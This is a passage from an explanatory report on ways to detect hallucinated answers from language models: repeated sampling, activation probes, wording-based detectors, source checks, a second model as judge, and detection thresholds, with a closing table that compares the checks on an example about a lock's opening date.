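Repeating the question ten times also takes a lot of compute. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in just the first token of its answer could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For three models and two sets of short factual questions, it did so at least as well as comparing repeated answers. The method suits answers of a few words, but these results don't show that it would work for a long report.

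### Reading a model's activations

A second approach is to look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. Developers record this activity as the model writes answers they know to be right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They then run the probe on new answers. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to ordinary users of their chatbots.

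Probes often work well on the kind of question they were trained on and badly on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) built detectors from individual neurons associated with hallucination. The detectors failed when moved from one field of knowledge to another, and some scored below chance, meaning they tended to mark wrong answers as sound. In Naboulsi's work on citations, a probe trained on general true and false statements also failed to transfer, doing no better than chance at spotting invented references.

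Probes also become unreliable when they are moved to another model. In *CHORD* (2026), three established methods worked well on the model their training examples came from, but performed close to chance on two other models of about the same size.

Other designs transfer better. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a separate "observer" model read the finished answer, so it doesn't matter which model wrote it. Probes trained on one dataset scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from another, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, even though the first dataset also contained summaries. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) measures how unstable a model's signals become as a conversation continues, and this method transferred well between many of its six datasets. Detectors therefore often fail in a new field, but not always, and each one needs testing on the kind of material it will check.

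### Judging an answer by its wording

Some detectors use only the question and the answer. A program called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar words and topics get similar numbers. The detector then checks whether the answer's numbers are close to those a sound answer would usually have.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) shows that standard tests overstate how well such detectors work. In HaluEval, a popular test, ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers. Given a true and a false answer to the same question, simple comparisons picked out the true one 88% to 97% of the time. When a person had written the false answers from memory, the figure fell to 69% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Marín suggests that text written to be false carries traces of the instruction. This may partly explain the high scores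 of *Grounding Probes* on questions, which also come from HaluEval.

The human-written set has only 212 pairs, all by one person, so its results are rough at best. In this set, detection was 87.8% for subjects that call for an explanation, where a wrong answer tends to include words from a neighbouring topic, but 56.9% for subjects with a fixed template, where a wrong answer can keep the form and change only the content.

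The detectors did worst when a false answer shared the wording of the true one. A sentence encoder rates "Sydney" and "Canberra" as equally suitable answers to a question about Australia's capital. On 817 pairs of true answers and common misconceptions, Marín's own measure scored 0.535, close to chance. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, scored 0.311, so it usually rated the false answer higher. Marín attributes this to an assured tone, which also sways human readers. The misconceptions were short and assertive, while the true answers were longer and more hedged.

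### Checking claims against sources

The methods above look for signs of doubt or odd wording. A source check looks for evidence:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Find the source that each claim cites, or search for a relevant one.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. Flag every claim that lacks support.

Many citation checks only confirm that the source exists. Such a check catches an invented book but misses a real court decision cited for a point it doesn't address, as with *Perconti*. It can also make real articles look invented when they are missing from the index, as in the Ukrainian study.

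The tests on legal citations suggested that finding the right text is a large part of the difficulty. A source check can also fail by fetching a page about another person with the same surname. The claim will then match the page even though both are about the wrong person.

### Asking a second model

A second model can judge an answer when given the question and the answer, sometimes with a source or a correct answer for comparison. Its reliability depends heavily on this comparison material. When Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answers to 336 trivia questions, its marks agreed with human marks on 97% of them. GPT-4o only had to recognise whether two short answers meant the same thing.

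Without such material, the judge relies on its own knowledge and reasoning. It can still catch some errors when it sees them in a new conversation, as GPT-4 did when it rejected most of its own false claims. Judging reasoning is harder, and the panel of models that looked for shortcuts in mathematical solutions missed many that human experts found.

A second model can miss an error because it makes the same one. All four models in the test of similar scientists chose the wrong person on the same ten questions, so any of them would probably have approved the others' mistakes. Agreement between two models is better evidence if one of them has consulted a source.

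### The cost of acting on a warning

Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be before the system withholds an answer. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with a confidence signal that has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, about the best they found for realistic factual questions, it would still discard about 28%. It would discard less than 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

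A model can keep a doubtful answer and hedge it. For example, "I think it opened in 1931, but I'm not certain" preserves a possibly correct answer and lets the reader know to check it. This works only if the hedge reflects the model's real uncertainty about that answer. If the model hedges everything, readers can't tell which answers are doubtful. Hedging also doesn't help when the model is certain but wrong.

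A detection threshold that works for one subject can fail in another just because errors are more or less common there. In *HalluScan* (2026), models hallucinated in 93% of answers to scientific questions and 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions, and thresholds tuned on the scientific questions were almost useless on the common-sense ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. About 98% of its warnings would be correct on the scientific questions, but only about 9% would be on the common-sense questions, where people would soon learn to ignore them.

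### Each check against the four forms

The table applies the checks to the four wrong answers about Marta Oldenkamp's lock. The entries are expectations based on how each check works, not measured rates.

| Check | Invented date: "14 May 1934" | Invented book by P. Reinders | "Began in 1926, took five years, opened in 1929" | Year of Maarten's bridge: "1924" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the question | Good if the date varies | Good if the details vary | Misses a mistake the model always makes | Poor if the model always says 1924 |
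| Read the activations | Fair on familiar material | Fair if the probe has learned from citations | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Look up whether it exists | No help | Good with a complete catalogue | No help | Passes, because the bridge did open in 1924 |
| Compare with a source | Good | Good | Shows that 1929 is wrong, but not why | Good if the source is about the lock |
| Ask a second model | Depends on what it knows | Poor without a catalogue | Good | Poor if it makes the same swap |

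A faulty sum, such as a wrong answer to 1926 plus five, is the easiest error to catch, because a reader, a calculator or a second model can redo it. Asking the same question several times works best on invented details, because a model with no fact to recall is likely to give different answers. It may still repeat one answer if that guess is much more probable than the others under the model.

Entity confusion gets past the most checks. The model may give the same wrong year every time, with a high token probability, because it has learned a real fact about something else. The answer sounds plausible, and a search for "Oldenkamp, Veldhaven, 1924" finds a real opening ceremony, but for something else. To catch the error, a checker has to look up the year in the lock's own records rather than search for something that opened in 1924, which would seem to confirm the mistake.
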